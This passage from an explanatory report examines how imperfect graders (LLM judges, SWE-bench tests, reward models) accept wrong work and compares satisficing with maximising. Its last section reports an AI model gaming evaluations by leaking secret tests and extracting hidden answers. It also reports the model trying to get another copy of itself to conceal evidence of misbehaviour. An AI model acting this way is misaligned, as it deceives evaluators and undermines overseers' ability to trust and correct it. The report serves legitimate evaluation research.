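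More judge calls help so little on MATH-500 because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently half the time, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of them. Some wrong answers are persuasive, and asking another judge doesn't help much with those.

### Software patches that pass every test

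HumanEval exercises are a few lines long. SWE-bench is a benchmark for larger jobs, in which an AI agent has to write a patch that fixes a real problem reported in an open-source software project. The grader is the set of tests the project's developers wrote. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that professional programmers checked in advance. Another version, SWE-bench Lite, contains 300.

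In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that had passed the original tests. They used GPT-4o to write more tests and ran these on both the agents' patches and the human developers' fixes. When a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. In one problem, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test covered only missing values in both inputs. One agent's patch handled that case but stopped with an error when only one input had missing values.

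The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 23 of the 300 problems in Lite and 26 of the 500 in Verified. Of the agents' passing patches for those problems, 28.4% in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. The researchers also found that the program that reads the test results had misread some of them. Altogether, they identified 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had recorded as correct.

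Those percentages cover only the problems with inadequate tests, so the overall error rate among passing patches could be far lower. The count of 345 could also be too low, because the additional tests miss a wrong patch if they don't trigger its fault. The study shows that expert-checked tests still pass wrong patches, but it doesn't give the error rate for the whole benchmark.

### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

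Passing more tests still doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers will accept a patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches for three SWE-bench projects. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the patches, which covered 95 problems. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) without being told whether a human or an AI had written it.

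The reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a lot, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches satisfy the reviewers on 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, about 56% of the patches passed the tests. METR's averages imply that reviewers rejected about 63% of these passing patches, or about 43% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half. The results were similar when a patch only had to be at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

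Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A badly written patch is only a nuisance, so the share that would cause damage is much lower than the 43%. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems.

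The review is still the closest available comparison to the case that worries critics of satisficing, in which a grader measures only part of what people want and the actor does whatever satisfies the grader. The tests checked whether the program behaved correctly on certain inputs, but not whether the code was readable or followed the project's conventions. Many patches lacked these qualities, and this didn't require anyone to design a deceptive patch.

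### Tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution can fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

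In METR's review, tests rejected valid patches much less often than in OpenAI's. METR's reviewers looked at a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. Both results could be right, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up.

A grader that rejects good work wastes effort and also raises the harmful share of the work that passes. If 20% of passing patches are wrong and the tests start rejecting half of the correct ones, the share of wrong patches rises to 33%, even though a wrong patch is no more likely to pass than before.

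### Maximising and satisficing with the same grader

Most of these studies examine only a pass/fail rule. Iyengar's data can also be used to compare a threshold directly with maximising. An agent made at least 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified problems, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. The threshold rule picked at random among the patches rated above 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the maximising rule picked the highest-rated patch.

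With two or more attempts, picking the highest-rated patch solved more problems than using any of the thresholds. With only one attempt, requiring a rating of 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected some correct patches and there were no others to choose from. The highest ratings in this experiment were therefore more trustworthy than the merely good ones, contrary to the assumption behind satisficing.

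This result may not hold for larger searches. The comparison used at most 16 attempts per problem, so a fault that affects one patch in a million would almost never appear. It also scored submitting nothing the same as submitting a wrong patch. When wrong work is much worse than no work, rejecting every attempt can be the right decision, and a threshold looks better.

Another comparison in the paper had mixed results. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many graders was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of answers, while using judges' accept-or-reject verdicts was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call was right 46% to 49% of the time. The two rules used different graders, so the quality of the graders, rather than the rule, could explain the results.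 Still, the results suggest that designers should test whether to maximise for each grader and type of task, at least when mistakes do little enough harm to allow testing.

### Thresholds on some qualities and not others

A system can also set thresholds for some qualities while maximising another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that makes a language model's replies as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness score above a set level. It adjusts the probability of each word as the model writes, without retraining the model.

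To justify the threshold, the researchers used Zephyr-7B, a small language model, to generate 20 replies to each test prompt, and scored their harmlessness with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. They divided the scale into six equal ranges and asked GPT-4 to judge replies from each. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. Raising a reply's score from −12 to −1 therefore seems to matter much less than raising it from −30 to −12, which is when satisficing makes sense.

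GPT-4 judged up to a tenth of the passing replies harmful. The researchers took equal numbers of replies from each score range, so the harmful share in normal use depends on how often the model writes replies in each one. Zephyr's replies weren't optimised for a high harmlessness score, so the 90% figure might not hold for replies optimised to reach −12.

With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat an existing method for combining several goals by a margin of 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its replies at least as good as the alternative. But the threshold applies to the expected harmlessness score, so individual replies can still fall below it. For example, a model that scored −6 on 80% of its replies and −36 on the rest would meet a threshold of −12 on average. The method also solves its equations only approximately, so it may miss even the average target. Protecting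 against rare, very harmful replies would require checking each reply separately.

### Training against the grader

In all the studies so far, the grader selected from whatever the model proposed. Training against a grader changes what the model proposes, so the share of bad proposals can rise from almost none to almost all.

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran synthetic experiments in which a "gold" reward stood in for true quality. They showed that optimising harder against an imperfect copy of the gold reward could make the gold reward fall. This happened both when they trained a model on the copy's ratings and when they only used those ratings to pick the best of n answers.

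In one extreme case, from the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the small model trained on an unlimited reward almost never beat the model it started from, though its reward had kept rising. If a designer set a threshold using the original model's answers, nearly all of the trained model's answers would pass easily and yet be worse than the original's.

They repeated the comparison with four models on a second set of conversations, this time testing only the unlimited reward and the sigmoid reward that had worked best:

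| Model | Unlimited reward | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Quality declined gradually after about 10,000 steps | Improved steadily |
| Gemma2-9B | Win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps | Stayed stable |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapsed between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps | Win rate stayed above 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | Improved gradually | Improved gradually |

The larger Gemma model collapsed much sooner than the smaller one, but the difference can't be attributed to size because the researchers used different training settings for each model. Some models can train on an unlimited reward for a long time without obvious trouble, as Qwen did.

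Another language model judged these comparisons, so a shared weakness could have affected the results. To check, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from one of the bounded-reward runs. One preferred the trained model's answer 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the individual pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

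Limiting the reward wasn't enough by itself to prevent exploitation. The researchers also tried a sigmoid with the same upper limit that stays almost flat at first and then rises abruptly. The model learned slowly with this reward and later began exploiting it anyway. The researchers concluded that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

The bounded reward also had only a limited effect on the best model at any point in training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The first-passing rule had a similar advantage over best of n, because designers didn't have to find the ideal search limit.

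### Agents that cheat

Critics of satisficing worry most about actors that know they are being graded and look for ways around the grader, as recent AI agents sometimes do. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. The evaluation used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

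METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that does this is looking for the grader's faults, whereas the HumanEval models found them by accident.

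METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
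| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and its tasks aren't long enough to support an estimate of 270 hours. Even so, a pass/fail grader that couldn't recognise cheating would have made the model look at least 20 times as capable as METR's usual method did.

The time horizon doesn't measure what share of the passing work was dishonest, and METR's summary gives no overall rate. But excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so every attempt at them involved cheating. A system that accepted the first passing attempt at one of those tasks would have accepted a cheat. A threshold can't help on those tasks because the actor made no honest attempts.

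This happened on long tasks, which fits the prediction that satisficing is weakest when honest success is difficult, but it also fits less worrying explanations. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often the model cheats, so clearer rules might have produced more honest attempts. Extracting an answer from a test environment is also far less serious than harming people, even if both involve ignoring what the designers wanted.

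METR could separate the honest attempts from the cheating ones only because it detected the cheating. Its detection method is another grader, with an unknown error rate. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably have noticed anything worse. But OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require much deeper access to the developer's internal systems than a pre-release evaluation normally provides.
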